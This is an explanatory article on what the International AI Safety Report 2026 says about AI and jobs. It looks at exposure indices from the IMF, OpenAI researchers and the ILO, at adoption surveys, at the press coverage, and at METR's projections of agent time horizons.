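# What the International AI Safety Report 2026 Found on Jobs and Automation

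## What the report is and what it says about work

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how people might manage them. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The review is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Its second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit on AI in India. It runs to 220 pages, five of them on the labour market, according to Transformer's interview with the chair, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In those five pages, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report no measured effect of AI on total employment so far, some signs of trouble for people at the start of their careers, and wide disagreement among economists about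 what comes next.

### Origin, authors and review

The mandate dates from November 2023, when 30 nations at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to build a shared account of the evidence. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The UK government also commissioned the second edition, according to the official press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. The government states on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that neither industry nor any government influenced the content. For the 2026 edition, the writers likewise claim full discretion over the content.

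Just over 30 people wrote the text, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. The figure of "over 100 experts" repeated in most coverage includes advisers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel of government nominees, senior advisers, and people from companies and civil society organisations, and the writers decided which comments to take up. The panel covers 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States had a member on the 2025 panel but is not on the 2026 list. Panel members give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. The writers make no specific policy recommendations.

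The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which sell the systems under review. As a partial safeguard, the report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk. In the labour section, these include one of the main exposure studies and Microsoft's estimates of AI use by country.

Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who studies AI and labour markets, was in the report's writing group. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who expects AI to have fairly modest economic effects, was a senior adviser. The informal reviewers included David Autor, also of MIT and known for research on how computers change the tasks within jobs, and Anton Korinek, an economist who has modelled far more drastic outcomes than Acemoglu expects. People on both sides of the dispute over AI's economic effects presumably had a chance to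 object to how the section on work describes it.

The report draws on evidence published before December 2025. The employment evidence covers an earlier period, because researchers need months to obtain job records and write up their results. A paper from autumn 2025 can describe the labour market of that summer at best. The employment findings therefore concern the chatbots and early coding agents of roughly 2023 to mid-2025. Agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little human help, have improved a great deal since then.

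### Tasks, exposure and automation

A job is a bundle of tasks. A customer service agent answers routine questions, calms angry callers, decides on refunds and reports faults to the engineers. An AI system might handle the routine questions well and the angry callers badly, so whether AI can "do the job" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Researchers usually score each task separately, then add up the scores for each occupation. In a literature review, the European Training Foundation (2026), an EU agency, found that early studies focused on whole jobs disappearing, while later, more refined studies found that the most common effect was a change in the mix of tasks within an occupation.

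*Exposure* is the degree to which AI could technically perform or assist with a job's tasks, and *adoption* is actual use. If AI could draft most of a law office's letters but the partners have banned it, the office's secretaries have high exposure and no adoption. A job's exposure also doesn't show whether AI will help or hurt the people who do it. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) treated exposure as a potential for productivity gains, which might raise wages for some workers and lower them for others.

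That distinction corresponds to the one between *automation*, in which AI does a task in place of a person, and *augmentation*, in which AI makes a person more productive at a task the person still does. Either can help or hurt workers. Suppose augmentation lets ten translators do the work of twenty. All ten keep their jobs if lower prices double the demand for translation, but only five are needed if demand stays the same. The effect of automation depends partly on which tasks it removes. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, automating the expert parts of a job lets more people qualify for it, so employment grows and wages fall, while automating the novice parts makes the job more demanding, so wages rise and employment falls.

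### The findings on the labour market

The International AI Safety Report 2026 begins its section on work with an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging economies have high exposure to general-purpose AI. Exposure here means that the technology could affect a job, whether or not any employer has bought it.

AI adoption has been fast and very uneven. More than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. Among American workers, use rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also puts use at 18% in the US information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture, but these figures were at least fourteen months old when it came out. Nearly the same figures appear in the January 2025 edition, whose writing ended on 5 December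 2024. In that edition, they refer to the share of businesses that report using AI of any kind.

Workplace experiments mostly show productivity gains of 15–30% on the tasks studied. The report cautions that such gains can raise or lower employment, for the reason shown by the example of translators.

The finding that drew most attention is in the executive summary, where Bengio and colleagues write, "Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment." They also mention signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. The finding on overall employment rests mainly on national studies from Denmark and the United States. The finding on early-career workers rests on two American studies of employment by age and a British study of hiring. Evidence from online freelance platforms points to narrower effects. Demand for writing and translation fell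 after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

The summary makes a somewhat stronger claim than the section it summarises, which reports "no discernible relationship" between overall employment and AI exposure or adoption. That finding covers two rich countries less than three years after ChatGPT's release, so there could still be small effects there and larger ones elsewhere. The phrase "such as writing" also doesn't quite fit the evidence. The section's evidence on writers comes from freelance platforms and isn't broken down by age, while its evidence on young workers concerns exposed occupations in general.

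Later reviewers have interpreted the early-career evidence differently. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says AI may partly explain the tough job market for young workers, with unemployment among new US graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. A reviewer at Brookings, a research institute in Washington, says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes disagreement among economists about the future of work and does not try to settle it. Some expect modest effects on the whole economy and little change in employment levels. Others argue that AI that outperformed people at nearly all tasks would substantially reduce both wages and employment. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people can, and whether new kinds of work will appear that it cannot do. The more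 hopeful economists can point to earlier waves of automation, which caused real hardship for displaced workers but were followed in the longer run by strong wage gains for many workers. But earlier machines always left a large range of tasks that people could do more cheaply, so this precedent is a good guide only to the extent that AI does too.

Disruption would probably come faster if agents learned to manage long sequences of work within a few years. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes a trend that would bring software tasks of several hours within reach by 2027. Slow adoption would soften the disruption. The report also forecasts that AI will shift some income from workers to shareholders and benefit rich countries sooner than poor ones.

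The report lists gaps in the evidence that affect how much weight its employment findings can carry. Data on AI use by occupation is scarce, particularly outside the United States, so most researchers use exposure as a stand-in. This tends to blur the results, because a study that counts a law office as heavily affected when nobody there uses AI will understate whatever effect AI has in the offices that do use it. Researchers also know little about the new jobs that AI creates, and studies of retraining programmes show mixed results.

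### Difference-in-differences

Several of the employment studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher measures the change over time in a group that AI should affect, then subtracts the change in a group that it should affect less.

| | Employed in 2022 | Employed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure occupations | 1,000 | 1,010 | +1% |
| Low-exposure occupations | 1,000 | 1,040 | +4% |

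The high-exposure group grew by 1%, while the other group grew by 4%. If the high-exposure group would also have grown by 4% without AI, it is 30 jobs short, and the estimated effect is 1% minus 4%, or −3 percentage points. A simple count before and after would not show this shortfall, because the high-exposure group still grew.

The estimate depends on that "if", which economists call the assumption of parallel trends. Suppose interest rates rose in 2022 and hurt software firms more than hospitals. Software work is highly exposed to AI, so some of the −3 points would be due to interest rates. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together before 2022, which helps but cannot rule out another shock that arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT.

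AI can reduce employment in one group relative to another without changing total employment. Suppose that without AI both groups would have reached 1,025, and that because of AI 15 people took low-exposure jobs instead of high-exposure ones. The table would still show 1,010 and 1,040, and the method would still give −3 points, even though the economy lost no jobs. If AI instead slowed hiring equally in both groups, the subtraction would remove the effect and the researcher would find nothing. Difference-in-differences measures how one group fared relative to another, so using it to estimate the effect on aggregate employment (employment across the whole economy) takes extra assumptions. The same caution applies to a null result that comes from comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones.

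### From "profound" to "no effect"

Much of the evidence on employment is new since the first edition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that "many people could lose their current jobs", but noted that many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the losses. The first edition (Bengio et al., January 2025) stated that the effects on the labour market would "likely be profound".

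That phrase applied to possible future scenarios in which AI outperforms people on many complex tasks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 was milder about the AI that existed at the time, saying it would probably change many jobs, create some and eliminate others. The report had very little employment data to draw on. One study had found that writing jobs on a freelance platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In a survey of firms that used AI, 27% reported that it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases. The report noted a lack of comprehensive studies of long-term effects on employment and wages.

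In an October 2025 interim update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that headline figures for jobs and wages had "changed little", and cited one study suggesting that employment of young workers in AI-intensive roles may have been falling. Four months later, the second edition included the national studies from Denmark and the United States, a second American study of young workers, the British study of hiring, and the steep rise in American workers' use of AI.

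So the two editions are consistent on the facts, because "profound" described a future with much stronger AI and "no effect" describes measurements up to 2025. Their tone about the future does differ. The 2025 edition gave the conditional warning as its own view, in the summary box at the head of the section. In the corresponding place, the 2026 edition says that economists disagree and presents the warning as the view of one camp. It still predicts that AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks.

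### How the press summarised it

Guardian readers could easily have missed the condition that AI outperforms people on many complex tasks. The newspaper's article on the first edition, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025), leaves it out and says the impact on jobs will "likely be profound", particularly if agents become highly capable. A year later, *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’* (Milmo, 2026) put jobs last among seven takeaways, under the heading that the impact "remains unclear". Anyone who read both articles would think the report had backed away from its earlier claim, but the editions show little sign of that.

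The 2026 article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, is otherwise a fair summary. Milmo reports both the null result from Denmark and the United States and the slowdown in British hiring. However, he leaves out the American studies of young workers, which makes the early-career evidence look thinner than it was. He also repeats the 18% and 1.4% adoption figures as if they were current.

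Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) has the opposite slant. It reports that economists disagree and that junior positions in writing and translation seem most at risk, and it includes a warning of "civil unrest" from Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan. It omits the finding of no overall effect on employment. Lawyers at Covington, writing on the firm's blog Inside Privacy (2026), came closest to the section's own balance. They reported no significant effect on overall employment so far, with possible effects on junior workers in exposed occupations such as software engineering and customer service.

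Some coverage of the report left out employment. Canadian technology news site BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* covers capabilities, scams, cyberattacks and weapons, but not employment. This may be partly because the official press release barely mentions jobs. Bengio's office left them out of its list of key highlights, and the only mention of employment in the PR Newswire text comes from the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who promised that the technology would deliver "new job opportunities".

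## How many jobs AI could affect, and how many workers use it

The estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff note that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in January 2024. The note also gives figures of 26% for low-income countries and almost 40% for the world. People who quote these numbers rarely mention how the IMF economists defined an exposed job, which differs somewhat from what most readers would assume.

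### How the IMF scored exposure

The exposure scores come from an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and that the IMF economists adopted. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*. The index links ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. Crowdsourced ratings show how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. An ability's exposure, $A_j$, is the sum of its ten ratings.

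An occupation's score is a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

$$\text{exposure}_i = \frac{\sum_j A_j L_{ij} I_{ij}}{\sum_j L_{ij} I_{ij}}$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is how common ability $j$ is in occupation $i$, and $I_{ij}$ is how important it is there. Both come from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations. If a clerk's job used only two abilities, reading (exposure 5, combined weight 3) and lifting (exposure 1, combined weight 1), the clerk would score (15 + 1) / 4 = 4. A porter with the weights reversed would score 2.

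These scores have no natural unit, so a 4 means only "more exposed than a 2". To turn scores into a share of jobs, Cazzaniga and colleagues ranked the occupations, called everything above the median "high exposure", and counted how many people in each country work in those occupations. Advanced economies employ many managers, professionals and clerks, so 60% of their workers are in high-exposure occupations. Economies with more farming and manual work have a smaller share. The comparison across 142 countries uses 72 broad occupational groups. For six countries the economists had more detailed data, and found shares of almost 70% in the UK, about 60% in the US, 41% in Brazil and 26% in India.

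Progress in AI therefore doesn't necessarily raise the 60% figure, which mostly reflects the kinds of work people do in rich countries. If every AI application became ten times as useful, the ranking of occupations would stay the same, and so would the share of workers above the median.

### Who might gain and who might lose

High exposure could be good or bad for a worker, so the IMF economists added a second score, called complementarity, for AI's potential to support the people in an occupation instead of replacing them. Judges, their standard example, are highly exposed because AI can read and write legal text, but few societies would let unsupervised software hand down rulings.

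To measure this, Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of O\*NET's 57 descriptions of working conditions and grouped them into five components: face-to-face communication and public speaking; responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health; physical conditions; the consequences of errors and the weight of decisions; and how routine the work is. They added a sixth for the education and training a job requires, reasoning that long training leaves room to teach people to use AI. The complementarity score, θ, is the unweighted average of the six components on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranges from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

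In the working paper, θ serves to mark down exposure:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Exposure therefore falls by 47% for an oral surgeon and by 27% for an occupation with median complementarity. In the 2024 note, the economists instead grouped workers by whether their occupations scored above or below the median on exposure and complementarity.

| Share of employment | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
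|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Emerging economies | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 74% |

Workers in the 27% could see higher productivity and wages if they learn to use AI. Those in the 33%, which includes clerical workers and telemarketers, face a greater risk of falling demand for their work. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast that a third of jobs will disappear. The risk also applies more to the jobs than to the people in them, since some workers can move to other jobs. In Brazil and the UK, more than a third of college-educated workers who left jobs now classed as low-complementarity moved to jobs with higher complementarity. Workers without a degree moved less easily.

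The risk falls fairly evenly across income levels, whereas earlier automation mainly affected middle-income workers. The potential gains go mostly to higher earners. In most of the six countries with detailed data, women are more likely than men to have high-exposure jobs. In all six, graduates are more likely to have such jobs than people with less education.

The split between winners and losers is less reliable than the exposure ranking, because it depends on working conditions that the economists chose by judgement. They also expect the split to become outdated, since societies may hand over work they now reserve for humans as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. The two IMF papers also classify some occupations differently. The 2024 note lists surgeons among the high-exposure occupations, but the working paper, which used the same index three months earlier, puts them in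 the low-exposure half.

### Whether "highly exposed" matches the source

Bengio and colleagues call these jobs "highly exposed" to general-purpose AI, meaning that AI can technically perform or complement tasks in them. The label matches the IMF's, but the explanation is less accurate, because the IMF applies the label to any job that ranks above the median on the index and sets no threshold for technical performance. Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned against using the index to count how many workers AI affects, because it is only suited to ranking occupations. Three months later, all five co-wrote the note that supplied the headline figure, along with three others.

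The index also covers different kinds of AI. According to Pizzinelli and colleagues, it includes language models and image generators but not software that can think and act autonomously, while general-purpose AI, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, includes agents. A more careful claim is that about 60% of workers in advanced economies are in occupations whose abilities overlap with AI more than those of the median occupation. That is probably still true, but we can infer little from it about how much of anyone's job AI can do.

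### Counting tasks instead of abilities

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, tried to answer that question for the United States. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and one of them, Sam Manning, later joined the writing group of the International AI Safety Report 2026. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET and asked of each whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. Each task got one of three labels:

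- **E0:** the model doesn't save that much time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1:** a chatbot alone would halve the time.
- **E2:** a chatbot alone wouldn't, but software built on top of it could.

Human raters and GPT-4 both labelled the tasks. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that count as exposed, with core tasks given double weight. The lowest estimate counts only E1 tasks, the middle one adds E2 tasks at half weight, and the highest adds them at full weight.

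By the human labels, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed on the lowest estimate, and up to 49% do on the highest. On the middle estimate, which gives the paper's best-known results, about 80% of workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. The highest estimate is probably closer to today's position, because developers have now built much of the software that the raters had to imagine in 2023.

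The labels are uncertain. On the middle weighting, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed in about 66% of cases. The human raters knew language models well but had little experience of most of the jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in those jobs would give better labels. The labels also don't distinguish tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would do the work instead.

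The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland for *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). Respondents rated how far AI could automate tasks in their own broad occupational group. Experts then reviewed the ratings and discussed the disputed ones. The researchers used the results to build an AI system that scored the tasks in the international classification of occupations, from 0 to 1, on how far AI could automate them.

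An occupation's exposure category depends on both its average score and the spread of scores across its tasks. To reach the top category, an occupation needs an average of at least 0.6 that stays at or above 0.5 after subtracting one standard deviation, which means nearly all of its tasks are exposed. An occupation with a lower average can still count as exposed if some of its tasks score high enough. About a quarter of workers worldwide are in exposed occupations, ranging from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones. The top category, mostly clerical jobs, accounts for 3.3% of world employment. In high-income countries, it accounts for 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's.

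The ILO's average score fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 0.30 to 0.29, although AI had improved a lot. In 2023, tasks such as taking minutes and scheduling meetings scored as high as 0.9, but two years of practice showed that they still needed considerable human effort. Scores for web developers and some financial jobs rose over the same period. The 2025 scores reflect the technology at the start of that year, before most of the recent progress in agents, so a new assessment might well produce a higher average.

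### Scoring a judge by hand

An example from one occupation makes the gap between the IMF's 60% and the ILO's 34% easier to understand. Suppose a judge's work consists of five equally important tasks, and a rater applies the method of Eloundou and colleagues.

| Task | Label | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a routine order | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search for precedents | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
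| Summarise a long case file | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Preside over a hearing | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide the case | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of tasks exposed** | | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** |

The judge's job counts as mostly exposed only on the highest of the three estimates. This result depends heavily on the last label. A rater who thinks a chatbot could help the judge decide in half the time, with no loss of quality, would mark that task E1. All three estimates would then rise by 20 points, bringing the middle one above 50%.

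The IMF economists put judges in the high-exposure group because judging takes a lot of reading, writing and reasoning. Gmyrek and colleagues put them in the lowest category, "Not Exposed", with an average score of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The next category up requires the two numbers to add up to more than 0.4, and for judges they add up to 0.39. Lawyers, with 0.36 and 0.09, reach that category with a total of 0.45, though they are also highly exposed by the IMF's measure.

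These results differ because the studies measure different things. The IMF economists compare abilities, Eloundou and colleagues estimate time saved, and the ILO team assesses how far AI could automate each task. The results nearly agree for telephone sales, where the IMF economists give telemarketers high exposure and low complementarity, and the ILO team puts contact-centre salespeople in its top category. They differ most for professional jobs. This matters for employment studies that use exposure to sort workers into more and less affected groups, because a different index can move a whole profession from one group to the other.

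### Why exposure doesn't predict job loss

Even an accurate exposure score doesn't show whether automating a task would save money. Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues studied this question in 2024 for computer vision, AI that interprets images. In one of their examples, a small bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system would save roughly $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. The researchers found that, across the US economy, automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for tasks that computer vision could do.

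That percentage doesn't apply to chatbots. A vision system like those in the study needs its own data and training for each use, while the developer of a general-purpose model spreads its cost over millions of customers. A law office can try one for the price of a subscription. It would then pay mostly for checking the output, connecting the model to its files and reorganising the work, and these costs may fall as agents improve. Cost is still a barrier to automating office work, but probably a lower one than the bakery example suggests.

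Customers and managers may also refuse profitable automation. Gmyrek and colleagues doubt that many viewers want an avatar to read the evening news, or that banks will leave mortgage approvals entirely to AI. They describe their estimates as an upper limit on the share of employment that AI could affect if everyone adopted it fully.

Automation can also raise demand for the people whose tasks it takes over. Gmyrek and colleagues cite American bank tellers as an example. In the 1990s, machines took over their most routine task, handing out cash. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and demand for tellers rose. The ILO team doesn't treat this as a general rule. If AI takes over part of a job and nobody adds new tasks, employers may need fewer people.

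### What the IMF said in October 2026

At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI's effect on work a "slow-moving tsunami". Liu (2026) reports in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that Georgieva warned AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide. This matches the worldwide figure in the 2024 note and is presumably the same estimate. If so, it doesn't account for AI's progress since then or measure any observed effect on jobs, and it includes jobs that AI would improve.

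Divya Kirti, an economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, cited research in which hiring demand fell by about 10% in jobs where AI is more useful. Kirti added that employers still want people in these jobs but now look for workers who can do more with AI. The fall in hiring demand is an early sign worth taking seriously, but it doesn't by itself show that employment has fallen, because a firm may hire fewer people when fewer are leaving.

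Most of the headlines were about graduates. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the IMF warned that young people could find it harder to get a first job, and Georgieva said the consequences of AI were already becoming visible in advanced economies. Fore's *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* (2026) quotes Georgieva as saying that no young person wants a professional future as a barista. Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI Tsunami hitting jobs* (2026) reports that Singapore's president made the stronger claim that AI is already reducing demand for graduates' first jobs. The headline of Puri's *Graduates Face AI Job Crisis* (2026) says the IMF warned that AI "could wipe out" entry-level jobs, but the article's summary mentions only potentially fewer opportunities.

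### How many people use AI

Bengio and colleagues draw on four main sources for data on actual AI use. The first, by Bick and colleagues, compares how AI, the personal computer and the internet spread among Americans aged 18 to 64, counting from the first mass-market product in each case. For AI, that product is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The same number of years after launch, AI had more users than either of the older technologies. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because early PC buyers had to pay for an expensive machine, while most people could use ChatGPT free on a device they already owned. Still, it shows that AI can reach workers even if their employers haven't invested in it.

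Hartley and colleagues surveyed American workers and found that the share using AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and its figures were much lower, at 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Microsoft estimated use by country, mainly from anonymised data on Windows computers, adjusting for differences in computer ownership and for use on phones. It estimated that over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI.

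The sources report different figures mainly because they count different things, so the figures can differ and all be correct. In a hypothetical country with 100 firms, 90 have 10 workers each and 10 have 110 each. All the large firms have adopted AI, and half of their workers use it. None of the small firms has adopted it, but a third of their workers use a chatbot on their own initiative. A survey of firms would find that 10% use AI, while a survey of workers would find that 42.5% do. If the country also has 1,000 working-age people without a job, and 250 of them use AI at home, perfect device data would show that 37% of the working-age population uses it.

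Real surveys also introduce errors. The person who answers for a firm may not know whether staff use AI on their phones. The Census Bureau's question covered only AI used to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, so a builder whose bookkeeper drafts emails with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. Workers may overstate their use, or hide it if their employer disapproves. Device data doesn't depend on people's memories, but Microsoft has to estimate AI use on phones and on computers that don't run Windows, which is harder in countries where most people go online by phone.

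The survey of workers is the most useful of the four for judging the effect on jobs, but it has a large gap because it doesn't separate light users from heavy ones. It counts both a person who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a month and a programmer who hands most of the day's work to agents. None of the figures is more recent than 2025. Use has very likely grown since then, and agents have changed what a user can get done, so the 46% is best read as a minimum for the United States today.

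Low use in poorer countries doesn't necessarily protect their workers. The IMF economists expected these countries to see less disruption at first, and fewer benefits. But a joint paper by the ILO and the World Bank finds that disruption in developing economies may arrive faster than productivity gains, partly because of weak digital infrastructure, according to dig.watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*.

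## The projection that AI could do hours-long engineering tasks by 2027

To judge what agents might do next, Bengio and colleagues rely mostly on a trend in software engineering. They report that AI succeeds about 80% of the time on well-specified software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes, and that the length of tasks it can complete this reliably has been doubling every seven months. If the trend continues, they write, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Elsewhere they give 2028 as the date for tasks lasting several hours.

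Milmo's Guardian article, which also ran in the Irish Examiner, presents the projection as conditional and says that the trend concerns certain software tasks. It leaves out the 80% success rate and the condition that the tasks are well specified. Milmo then adds, "This is the scenario under which AI becomes a real threat to jobs." Bengio and colleagues don't quite make that connection. They warn of faster disruption if agents can handle long sequences of work across many domains, and a trend in software is only partial evidence that they will. Milmo later quotes their view that reliable automation of long tasks is infeasible for now.

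The chart behind the projection was famous well before the report came out, and people use it to support claims much broader than what it measures. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople constantly post screenshots of it on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The researchers used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and 14 take eight hours or more.

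To time the tasks, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years' experience and gave them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, these professionals earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

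The AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, in which each agent makes six separate attempts at every task and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 L)}}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the task, $H$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $L$ equals $H$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

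OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The report's section on current capabilities gives nearly the same figures for "the most capable systems". GPT-5's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, so a model with twice its horizon would succeed about 64% of the time on a task where GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time. That is a real improvement, but most people would expect more when Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

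Longer tasks are harder partly because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. METR's 2025 summary of the paper suggests that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps in a row and a 50% chance of completing 69. If length were all that mattered, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 it was more than five times as long, so tasks of the same length must differ a lot in how hard they are for AI.

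In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer might therefore find that an agent with a two-hour time horizon reliably completes some kinds of two-hour jobs but never completes others.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so a two-hour task may take an agent far less than two hours. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can work alone, and the report contributes to this misunderstanding. The Irish Examiner quotes it on "the time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate". A set of 1,000 one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task either, because 1,000 people could each do one. METR wants tasks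 whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

The human times also come from people new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time, so the horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over.

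### Working out the dates

If the horizon starts at $T_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$T = T_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

A horizon of 30 minutes at the end of November 2025, just before the report's cut-off for evidence, would grow to about six hours by the end of 2027 if it doubled every seven months. The 25 months between those dates allow about 3.6 doublings, which multiply the horizon by nearly 12. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. The table applies both rates to the 80% horizon.

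| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 1.8 hours | 4 hours |
| End of 2027 | 6 hours | 28 hours |
| Start of 2030 | 64 hours | about 1,350 hours |

The seven-month column matches the report's wording, since 64 hours is eight working days. The other column reaches tasks lasting several hours one year earlier, and by 2030 it reaches tasks that would take a person about eight months. The starting point matters much less. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 gives about seven hours at the end of 2027 instead of six.

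METR used an exponential curve because it fitted the data on models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve because nothing in the data suggested a slowdown. That is a fair reason to describe the past with an exponential, but an S-curve looks like an exponential until it bends, so the data couldn't have shown that a plateau was coming. Bengio and colleagues treat the projection as conditional for much the same reason, and set it beside OECD scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

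### The caveats, and a figure that doesn't fit

Bengio and colleagues point out that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unattended use in many professions. If a firm gives an agent 50 tasks a week, about ten will fail, and someone will have to identify them. If five tasks each depend on the one before, the chance that all five succeed is only about 33%.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% reliability would put its horizon at about half a minute. That estimate is unreliable, but it gives some idea of how much the horizon may shrink between 50% reliability and the level a payroll department or a hospital would want.

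The benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. Bengio and colleagues note that the tasks don't involve limited resources, incomplete information or coordination with others. They add that models are good at generating code but weaker at decisions about a program's overall design and at changes that run across many files. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It saw similar exponential trends in other domains, though from very different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs.

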